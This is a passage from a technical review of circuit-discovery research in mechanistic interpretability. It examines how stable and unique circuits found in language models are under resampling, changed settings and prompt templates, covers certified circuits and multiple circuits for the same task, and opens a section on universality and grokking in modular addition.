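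| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |

The means of the three columns are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80, but they are not quite comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. Over the five rows with all three values, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. This is surprising, because new or reworded prompts should change the data at least as much as resampling does. A bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts, which may explain part of the gap. But the circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, circuits from Llama-3.2-1B had an error of 0.66 under bootstrap resampling and 0.15 on new datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resampling.

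The circuits from the two Llama models were less stable than those from GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. This suggests that larger models are harder to study in this way, although the comparison includes only one small model and two versions of a larger one. GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement means little, because the circuit apparently consists of a single edge.

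Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 20 edges must share at least 18 edges to have an index above 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative, and in their own results only the single-edge circuit meets it.

Other circuits have been much more similar across samples of prompts. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether models expect a person or a thing as the next noun. "The bridge was inspected by the" suggests a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" suggests one like "storm". They ran EAP-IG on three samples of 500 prompt pairs in each of four models, GPT-2 small and three with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits from different samples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

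Punzo and colleagues used one sentence template and kept only the pairs on which the model clearly succeeded. They also enlarged each circuit until its faithfulness reached 85%, which required 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 and 7–13% in the other models. Any of these choices could have made the circuits more stable. Their result shows that EAP-IG can give stable circuits, but three samples are a weaker test than 100 bootstrap runs. The circuits transferred only partially to related tasks about animacy.

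### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the prompts fixed and changed the search. Their seven versions differed in

- how they estimated an edge's effect: by EAP, by one of two forms of EAP-IG, or from the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts alone;
- how they combined the scores across prompts: by the sum or the median;
- what replaced an edge's activation: its value on the corrupted prompt or an average.

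For each task, all seven circuits were compared with the most central of them, called the median circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the lowest overlap was 0.086 (3 shared edges out of 35) on the greater-than task and 0.071 (1 out of 14) on IOI. On the agreement task, all the overlaps were above 0.5.

Some of the low values are due to differences in circuit size. The two greater-than circuits that share three edges have 10 and 28 edges, so their index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. On IOI in the base Llama model, the index fell to 0.016 for a circuit of 7 edges and one of 448. That equals 7/448, so the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one. The index is low only because the two searches stopped at different sizes.

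Many of the circuits are also poor explanations. Those from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct have only 3 to 33 edges, and they gave a different answer from the full model on 69–82% of IOI prompts and 73–76% of agreement prompts. These circuits would fail a faithfulness test, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that pass.

But circuits with lower error also changed with the settings. The greater-than circuit with an overlap of 0.086 had an error of 0.20, about the same as the circuit it was compared with. In GPT-2 small, two IOI circuits with errors of 0.10 and about 0.11 shared only one edge, though one had 5 edges and the other 20. Low error may also be weak evidence that a circuit is correct here. On the agreement task in GPT-2 small, a circuit of one edge matched the full model's answer on 94% of prompts, and it is hard to believe that one edge performs the whole task.

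Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which gave 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those 464 edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and only a handful in more than 80%. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%. The circuits thus all excluded more than 98% of the model's edges and mostly shared a few central ones, but they differed in most of the rest. The Jaccard index does not show this pattern because it counts every edge equally.

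The circuit can also change with how the prompts are corrupted. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The search selected different edges at different strengths. Relative to its mean, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Stronger noise changes the input more, so the strength determines whether the search measures which edges carry small changes or which carry large ones. The researchers recommend repeating the search over a range of strengths to see which edges remain.

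The instability could come from too few prompts or from errors in the estimates, problems that better methods could reduce. It could also arise because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, in which case more data would not help.

### Prompts that trigger different circuits

Averaging over prompts gives a clear result only if the network handles all of them in roughly the same way. Suppose edge p has an effect of 1 on prompts written in template A and none on those in template B, while edge q does the reverse. In a sample with 52 A prompts and 48 B prompts, the averages are 0.52 for p and 0.48 for q. If there is room for only one more edge, the search keeps p. A second sample might contain 48 A prompts and 52 B prompts, and then the search would keep q, although nothing in the network has changed. (The example is invented.)

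Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the circuit depends on the prompt template. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. Some templates contained just a subject, such as "The [noun]", while others added a second noun, as in "The [noun] next to the [nouns]". The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Wu and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the template for IOI and the greater-than task, and in Pythia-160M.

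They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Without a complete circuit, interventions would also be unreliable. In one case, patching a circuit that should have encouraged a plural verb made the model favour a singular one, because they had found the circuit on a different prompt. But a limited number of circuits could still cover an unlimited number of templates. The many agreement templates in GPT-2 small produced only two clearly separate groups, and a researcher could describe two circuits.

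One response is to search for a separate circuit for each kind of prompt, rather than one for each task. According to Wu and colleagues, Franco and colleagues proposed this in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), after seeing the same dependence on templates with another search method. Wu and colleagues suggest going further by defining a task as the set of prompts that trigger the same circuit. Researchers would then need a way to decide when two circuits are the same.

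That decision affects how many groups they find, as Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, shows with addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each type he scored all of the model's roughly 79,000 edges, without choosing a subset, and then measured how similarly two types ranked the edges. Treating two types as equivalent when their rank correlation was at least 0.6 gave about five groups:

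- both numbers have the same number of digits;
- the numbers differ by one digit;
- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has a single digit.

At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 types formed one group, and as the threshold approached 1, each type became its own group. A plot that did not depend on the threshold also separated the five groups, which suggests that they reflect something in the model. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the groups. It was generally higher when the longer number came first, and reversing the order of the numbers could change it by more than 20%, although the sum is the same. Sun takes this as a sign that the model does not use one general procedure for addition. However, the correlation covers every edge, so thousands of unimportant edges can influence the grouping as much as the few that matter.

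Another possible remedy is to train networks that use one circuit for all phrasings. Earlier work found that transformers with most of their weights set to zero have smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues tested such models on two Python tasks, one of which is closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The models still used different circuits for different templates. In sparser models, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but on the quotation-mark task their overlap with the other task's circuits rose to a similar level. The greater overlap between templates may therefore come from components that serve many purposes rather than from a single shared procedure.

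### A more accurate score for each edge

Even with a single template, a noisy score can make the circuit depend on the sample. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), changes how EAP-IG adds up its gradients. Both methods move the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in K small steps. If a_k is an activation after k steps and g_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to it, the scores are

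EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation changed by an equal amount at each step. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved.

Take the metric min(m, 1) from the earlier example, with m = 0 on the corrupted prompt and m = 3 on the clean one, so the true effect is 1. Suppose that m is only 1 halfway between the prompts. With two steps, the gradients are 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives 3 · (1 + 0)/2 = 1.5, while CEAP gives 1 · (1 − 0) + 0 · (3 − 1) = 1. If another edge has a true effect of 1.2 and EAP-IG scores it correctly, it will rank the two edges in the wrong order.

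Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's underlying score never makes this mistake when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG's score can. The proof does not cover branches that feed into one another, as they do in a real transformer, so experiments are needed to show whether CEAP helps in practice. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each dataset and compared the circuits found from each sample, treating each template separately. In four GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The two methods had similar faithfulness and needed similar amounts of compute. CEAP is a reasonable replacement for EAP-IG, but it can't make a model use the same circuit for two templates.

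Some apparent variation arises simply because a circuit that is faithful on average can score extremely badly on individual prompts, as Miller and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues saw such scores even when they searched for each prompt's own circuit. On one prompt, the circuit's faithfulness differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.27 with 31 edges and by about 80 with a larger circuit.

Very bad faithfulness scores on single prompts mostly occur when the clean and corrupted prompts give nearly the same output, because faithfulness divides by the difference between those outputs. Before this division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others, and the effect was spread over more edges. The top edges contribute much more when the model's response is strong, while the minor edges contribute about the same amount, so the minor edges outside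 the circuit make up a larger share of the total when the response is weak. A very bad score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the search missed something important.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, look for the edges that stay in the circuit when the prompts change. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p, independently of the others.
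2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Keep an edge if its true rate of appearance is above a threshold τ, such as 95%, with high statistical confidence. Exclude it if its rate of absence is above τ. In all other cases, abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

Suppose someone then changes r of the prompts. A run that deletes all r of them gives the same result as before, and this happens in a share p^r of the runs. Even if every other run reversed its decision, an edge that had appeared in more than a share τ of the runs would still appear in more than τ − (1 − p^r). This is at least one half if p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ, so the majority stays the same for up to

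r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

changes, whether they add, remove or replace prompts. With τ = 0.95, deleting 60% of the prompts protects against one change, and deleting 99% protects against 59.

The paper's theorem states that a certified edge stays certified, but the proof shows only that the majority vote on that edge stays the same. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, one changed prompt could lower the share of runs that include an edge from 95% to 55%. Most runs would still include the edge, but the method would abstain on it and return a different circuit.

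The large values of r also depend on searches run on very few prompts. For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts per task and deleted 95% or 99% of them, which leaves an average of five prompts or one. At 99%, about 37% of the draws would contain no prompts, so the certificate depends partly on how the search treats an empty set. The guarantee applies to the vote among these tiny searches, not to the circuit that one search on all 100 prompts would find. It also doesn't show that an edge belongs in the circuit, because a mistake that the search method makes every time would be certified too.

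The certified circuits nevertheless did well in tests. For each kind of circuit, the table shows the smallest share of GPT-2 small's edges at which the circuit reached its best accuracy. The harder prompts contain distracting clauses that the search prompts did not.

| Task and test prompts | EAP-IG: edges | EAP-IG: accuracy | Certified: edges | Certified: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, ordinary | 30.0% | 100% | 12.9% | 100% |
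| IOI, harder | 80.0% | 99% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Longer IOI, ordinary | 20.0% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Longer IOI, harder | 30.0% | 85% | 29.7% | 91% |
| Greater-than, ordinary | 4.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Greater-than, harder | 4.0% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |

Removing the edges that appeared only some of the time made the circuits smaller without making them less accurate. They are still large, since 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges is about 4,200.

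The gains looked greater for image classifiers, but each circuit was built for one class and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit could score well by favouring its own class. On photographs chosen to fool such classifiers, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time, an ordinary circuit 60% and a certified circuit 94%. The certified circuit is so much more accurate than the full network that it does not describe how the network behaves.

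Repeating the certification with 40 different seeds gave nearly identical circuits for the image classes, with a mean overlap of 0.97. The seeds changed which images each run deleted from the same original dataset, so this shows that 1,000 runs are enough, but it doesn't show that a new dataset would give the same circuit. Because the method can store and reuse each image's scores, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one.

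### When the exact edges matter less

How stable a circuit has to be depends on what it is used for. CircuitSteer, the steering method described earlier, finds edges between sparse features, averages the directions of the connected features in each layer, and steers the model with these averages. Gaining or losing a few edges should therefore make little difference. Saadatinia and colleagues redrew the example texts with different seeds and report that the steering vectors and their effect on behaviour did not change.

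They also varied how many edges they kept. In Gemma-2-2B, a 30-edge circuit reduced the toxicity score by 0.229, and a 179-edge circuit reduced it by 0.244 but made the text less fluent. The smaller circuit is part of the larger one, so their Jaccard index is only 30/179, or 0.17, yet they steer the model about equally well. The choice between them hardly matters for reducing toxic text, but explaining where that text comes from would still require knowing whether the other 149 edges play a part.

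## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

Using more prompts should reduce the differences between circuits that come from sampling noise, but not those that arise because several circuits pass the test equally well. In the earlier example with two chains of heads, either chain gives the full score, so adding prompts will not show which one a search should keep. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies the term to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a good explanation.

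There are at least three possible reasons why many different circuits might pass. The network may contain several mechanisms for the behaviour. It may contain one mechanism with redundant connections, from which each search makes a different selection. Or the test may be so weak that it accepts circuits that do something the network never does. These readings predict different results:

| Reading | Removing one passing circuit | Trying it on other prompts | Making the test stricter |
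|---|---|---|---|
| Several mechanisms | The others still do the task, if they work on the same prompts | It fails where another mechanism is at work | Several different circuits still pass |
| One redundant mechanism | The task fails, because the circuit contains parts that all the circuits need | It still works | The central edges stay, and the rest still vary |
| Weak criteria | Hard to predict | It often fails | Most of the circuits no longer pass |

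### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subnetwork with all other nodes and edges removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that hold the algorithms' intermediate values. Both algorithms fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

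Some of these explanations are more alike than the counts suggest. In another XOR network, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. If the threshold for counting the neuron as "on" is between the highest and middle levels, the neuron computes "neither input is 1". If the threshold is between the middle and lowest levels, it computes "not both inputs are 1". Half of the 24 valid interpretations of one circuit use the first threshold, and half use the second. A single description of the neuron, that it counts the inputs that are 1, could replace both, but the search allowed only gates with two values.

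The algorithms overlap too. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this second network perfectly, in 12 placements. All four use the same neuron for "both inputs are 1" or its negation, and the same two neurons for "at least one input is 1" or its negation. Two of the formulas are different ways of writing the same logic. The main uncertainty is which of two interchangeable neurons the algorithm uses.

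When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

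When networks of a fixed size were trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of circuits fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found a similar pattern in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider layers led to many more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks left networks with a single causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

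Large language models have far more components than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so we can't infer from either trend how many circuits they contain. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. However, the part they searched was still tiny, with three neurons in each hidden layer.

They suggest that uniqueness may not always matter. Two explanations may be equally useful if both predict a network's behaviour and allow people to control it, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. For someone who wants to know how the network works, they recommend stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every component an explanation leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out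 one explanation in their experiments.

### Two circuits for IOI

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for very different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. They started from the mask method DiscoGP, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit R, they searched again with an additional penalty for reusing its edges:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e ∈ R} σ(l_e)

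Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph, l_e is the trainable number that controls edge e, and σ(l_e) rises from 0 to 1 as the edge becomes more likely to be kept. The search can still reuse an edge from R if the edge improves the circuit enough to outweigh the penalty.

For IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Without the penalty, the circuits found by two searches with different seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

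Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges,

with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The two circuits therefore share twice as many edges as chance predicts, even though the search was trying to keep them apart.

Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit and 7,382 appeared in at least one. A tiny ratio between these numbers is not surprising, because adding searches can only lower the first and raise the second. Random circuits of the same average size would have no edges in common after 20 draws and would together cover about 14,300, so the real searches found the same edges much more often than chance would predict. The 11 edges also gave the right name more than 90% of the time on their own, so they seem to be a core that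 the circuits share.

Chen and colleagues argue that several circuits are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads behind self-repair, which take over only after damage. One of their own tests counts against the circuits being independent. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the network chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were a complete alternative, the network should still have been able to use it. Either the 96 shared edges include some that both circuits need, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

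### How strict is the test?

A circuit passes this accuracy test if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if it gives both a much lower probability than "the". The test is therefore easier to pass than one that compares all the circuit's predictions with the model's. Chen and colleagues also repeated the IOI search with other methods, changing the seed for DiscoGP and Edge Pruning, and the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer.

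| Search | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP with the overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the right name | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the full distribution | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| ACDC, other activations set to zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
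| ACDC, other activations from corrupted prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |

The two versions of Edge Pruning give the most useful comparison because they differ only in their training objective. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 when the objective rewarded only the right answer, and 0.340 when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution. In the second case, almost half of an average circuit's edges appeared in all the circuits. On the docstring task, the lowest overlap rose similarly, from 0.109 to 0.344.

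Chen and colleagues think the second objective only makes the method look stable, because it keeps edges that serve the model's general predictions rather than the task. This is possible because matching the distribution also means matching the probabilities of words that are not names. But the stricter objective also rules out circuits that produce the right name in a different way from the model. In either case, much of the variety under the first objective depended on which parts of the model's output the researchers chose to ignore. An overlap of 0.340 is still compatible with real redundancy.

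The type of ablation also affects how much the circuits overlap. On average, about half of an ACDC circuit's edges appeared in all the ACDC circuits when activations outside the circuit were replaced with ones from corrupted prompts, compared with 14% when they were set to zero.

Chen and colleagues tested edge attribution patching by changing only the names in the prompts. Circuits with more edges overlapped less. This is weaker evidence that several circuits are equally valid, because the method's circuits did poorly on the task and changing the names could have added noise to the scores.

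### A circuit with three edges

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest subgraph that could still do IOI. They found a path of three edges:

input → MLP block in layer 0 → value input of head 7 in layer 10 → output

This path chose the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero, even though it cannot carry out the procedure that Wang and colleagues described.

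No edge leads to the head's query or key inputs. Its queries and keys are therefore the same at every position, and it attends equally to all the tokens it can see. At the last of n tokens, it outputs

W_O · (1/n) Σ_j W_V f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is what the first MLP block computes from token j and its position alone. The head simply averages something over all the tokens. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which has 14 tokens, "John" gets 2/14 of the attention and "Mary" gets 1/14.

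Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover. If it plays the same role here, it lowers the score for "John" about twice as much as the score for "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher score. The path would then produce the right answer based on how many times each name appears, without detecting a repetition, passing on its position or steering another head's attention. In the full model, the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and lowers the score for the right answer.

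This explanation is an inference from the edges, but it is easy to test. On prompts that mention both names twice, counting would not favour either name, but the full model still usually chooses the right one. If the path did much worse than the full model on these prompts, it would be a clear case of a circuit that passes the accuracy test without describing what the model does.

Chen and colleagues also use the path to argue that not even the smallest core is essential. They removed only the path's edges from the full model. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The path alone can't easily explain this pattern, since cutting one edge already stops a signal from passing along it. The drop must involve other routes that use the same edges. An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance, so the damaged model picks the wrong name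 more often than it would by guessing.

When all three edges were banned from the search, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. It succeeded only after the prompts were split by the order of the names, which makes the task much easier. If the repeated name always comes second in the opening clause, as in the example with Mary and John, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name. The result therefore shows that the model can do two easier tasks without these edges, but the edges remained necessary for this search on IOI as a whole.

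### What the theorem assumes

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also proves, under strong assumptions, that a task can have two faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof leaves out normalisation and assumes that the effects of edges on the logits add up, although the effects of components in real networks often depend on one another.

The theorem also assumes that two sets of edges exist that overlap little and have nearly the same total effect. A separate counting argument is meant to supply them. There are many ways to choose s edges from a total of E, and if they outnumber the distinguishable effects, two choices must have almost the same effect. In symbols, the argument needs at least

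C(E, s) > ( ⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1 )^D

where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose the edges, B is the largest effect of any single edge, δ is the tolerance, and D is the number of prompts times the number of logits per prompt. The proof counts one removable edge for each head and MLP block, which gives E = 156 for GPT-2 small. The left side can then be at most about 2^152, while the right side is at least 2^D. With two logits per prompt, the condition fails for more than 76 prompts, however large the tolerance. A finer graph with more edges would allow more prompts.

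Even when the condition holds, it implies only that the two circuits behave like each other. To show that they also behave like the model, the proof assumes that removing edges always changes every logit by less than half the gap between the model's two highest logits. Under this assumption, every circuit gives the model's answer, even one with no edges. The theorem is therefore weak support for the claim that real models contain many faithful circuits, and that claim depends on the experiments.

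### Circuits that differ but can replace one another

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also do different things. In their copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. They sorted words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixes all the bands. Common and rare words require the same copying procedure, so any difference between the circuits must come from the words or from the search.

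They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Their accuracy measure counts an answer as correct only if the right word is the most likely in the whole vocabulary, unlike the test with two names. The third and fourth columns give the average Jaccard index between circuits from the same band and from different bands.

| Model | Edges kept | Same band | Different bands | Accuracy with only the edges found in all five conditions, as a share of the full circuit's |
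|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| 160 million | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| 410 million | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| 1 billion | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, a statistically reliable difference in every model. In the larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

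In functional tests, however, the edges specific to one band helped the other bands nearly as much as their own. The researchers added these edges to the ones found in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The small advantage on their own band disappeared when the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros.

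In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictest core lacked. So the circuits have a common core, but counting only the edges that appear in every circuit misses much of it. The strictest core contained an unusually large share of the previous token heads and induction heads known to do this kind of copying.

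Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same word-frequency band.

These results are consistent with a single redundant mechanism, as is a ranking of the edges by EAP-IG score. Edges specific to one band mostly ranked near or below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while edges in the strict core ranked well above it. Each of ACDC's cuts affects the next, so a small change in the input can determine which of several nearly interchangeable edges survives.

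Removing any one of the 75 circuits left the model's accuracy at 0.44% or less. If the circuits were independent, the model could still have copied using the others, so this result again suggests that they share something essential. The test is not conclusive, because the researchers replaced the removed signals with ones from corrupted prompts, which can push the rest of the network towards wrong answers.

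Bayat Makou and colleagues are cautious about what causes the variation. They think their data show that ACDC is unstable and that several small subgraphs can perform the same task. Finding out whether the model itself has multiple independent pathways would take another experiment, in which researchers remove several circuits and see which others still work.

### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

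To check that their test doesn't always report interchangeable circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model should copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it should use only the last token to look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised table on MLP blocks.

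The same procedure found the difference in all six. The average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not improve accuracy on the other. This makes it less likely that the tests missed a large difference between rare and common words. They could still have missed a subtler one, because the two rules in this control were designed to be very different. ACDC also made one decision per edge for all token positions, so it could not distinguish bands that use the same edge at different positions.

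A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, gave similar results. Edges specific to one band helped 94–99% as much on the other bands as on their own, and the edges found in most conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this study, so the size difference seems limited to the copying task.

### Keeping an edge or keeping a whole component

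How different two circuits look also depends on whether the experimenter tests edges or whole nodes. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B, but not the one from A to C. An edge-level test corrupts the signal from A to C, while a node-level test leaves all of A's outgoing edges intact, including the one to C, because A is part of the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the strictest core, the edges found in all five conditions, at the edge level and at the node level. Its accuracy was higher in the node-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it went from about 12% to about 97%. Most of what made the core look complete came from edges outside it. Node-level scores can therefore hide both missing connections and differences between circuits that connect the same components differently.

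The measured overlap between circuits can depend heavily on whether researchers count edges or nodes. The two IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* had an overlap of 4.1% by edges and 64.2% by nodes. The node overlap is not strong evidence of a common mechanism, because the circuits included 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes, and two random selections of those sizes would have an overlap of about 54%.

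### Where different circuits may mean different mechanisms

Redundancy does not explain every case. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants, ran EAP-IG on each, and tested each circuit on the other variants, comparing its score with that of the circuit found on the variant being tested. With 5% of the edges, circuits transferred successfully in fewer than half of the pairs. For some pairs of IOI variants, in all three models, neither circuit was faithful on the other's prompts. One would expect this if the model uses different mechanisms for different versions of a task, and it agrees with the dependence on templates described in the previous section.

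A circuit for one IOI variant might still fail on another simply because it contains the right core but lacks a few supporting edges that the other variant needs. Similarly, in the copying experiment, the edges that all conditions shared did poorly on their own in the largest model, even though the circuits were interchangeable. Researchers could check this explanation for IOI by testing the edges that most variants share, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for the word bands. If those edges worked on all the variants, the failures would suggest redundancy and a badly placed cutoff. If they worked on none, separate mechanisms would be the better explanation.

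Comparing edges can also miss differences between circuits, because two circuits with the same edges may carry different signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues that one head in the IOI circuit can keep its general role while carrying different internal signals for different templates. Only interventions on those signals would reveal such a difference. These interventions must restrict how they map the network's signals to an algorithm's variables, since unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

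## Does retraining or fine-tuning a network change its circuits?

The circuits compared so far came from networks whose weights stayed fixed. Retraining a network from a new seed gives it different weights, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes the weights it already has. *Zoom In* claims that different networks form similar features and circuits. Researchers now call this claim the "universality hypothesis." If it is true, we can use the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small to learn something about models that nobody has examined.

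Two networks could have a circuit in common in at least three senses:

- They use the same components. Head 9 in layer 9 copies the name in both.
- They use the same kinds of component. Both have name mover heads somewhere.
- They carry out the same algorithm. Both discard the repeated name and output the other one.

There is no reason to expect independently trained networks to use exactly the same components. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes other ways to compare components, including by their function, their depth, when they form during training, and which other components they connect to. Of these, Trott considers only a shared function strictly necessary.

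### Adding numbers on a circle

The algorithm is easiest to compare in small networks trained on arithmetic. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number P. On a clock face, P is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. It memorised these pairs quickly, but only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it get nearly all the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking. The algorithm it learned treats numbers as angles:

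1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching formula for the sine.
3. The output matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. This is largest when c is the right answer.

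The network did this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the results rules it out.

A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the real logits with this sum lowered the loss on new pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results with different network depths, primes and amounts of training data.

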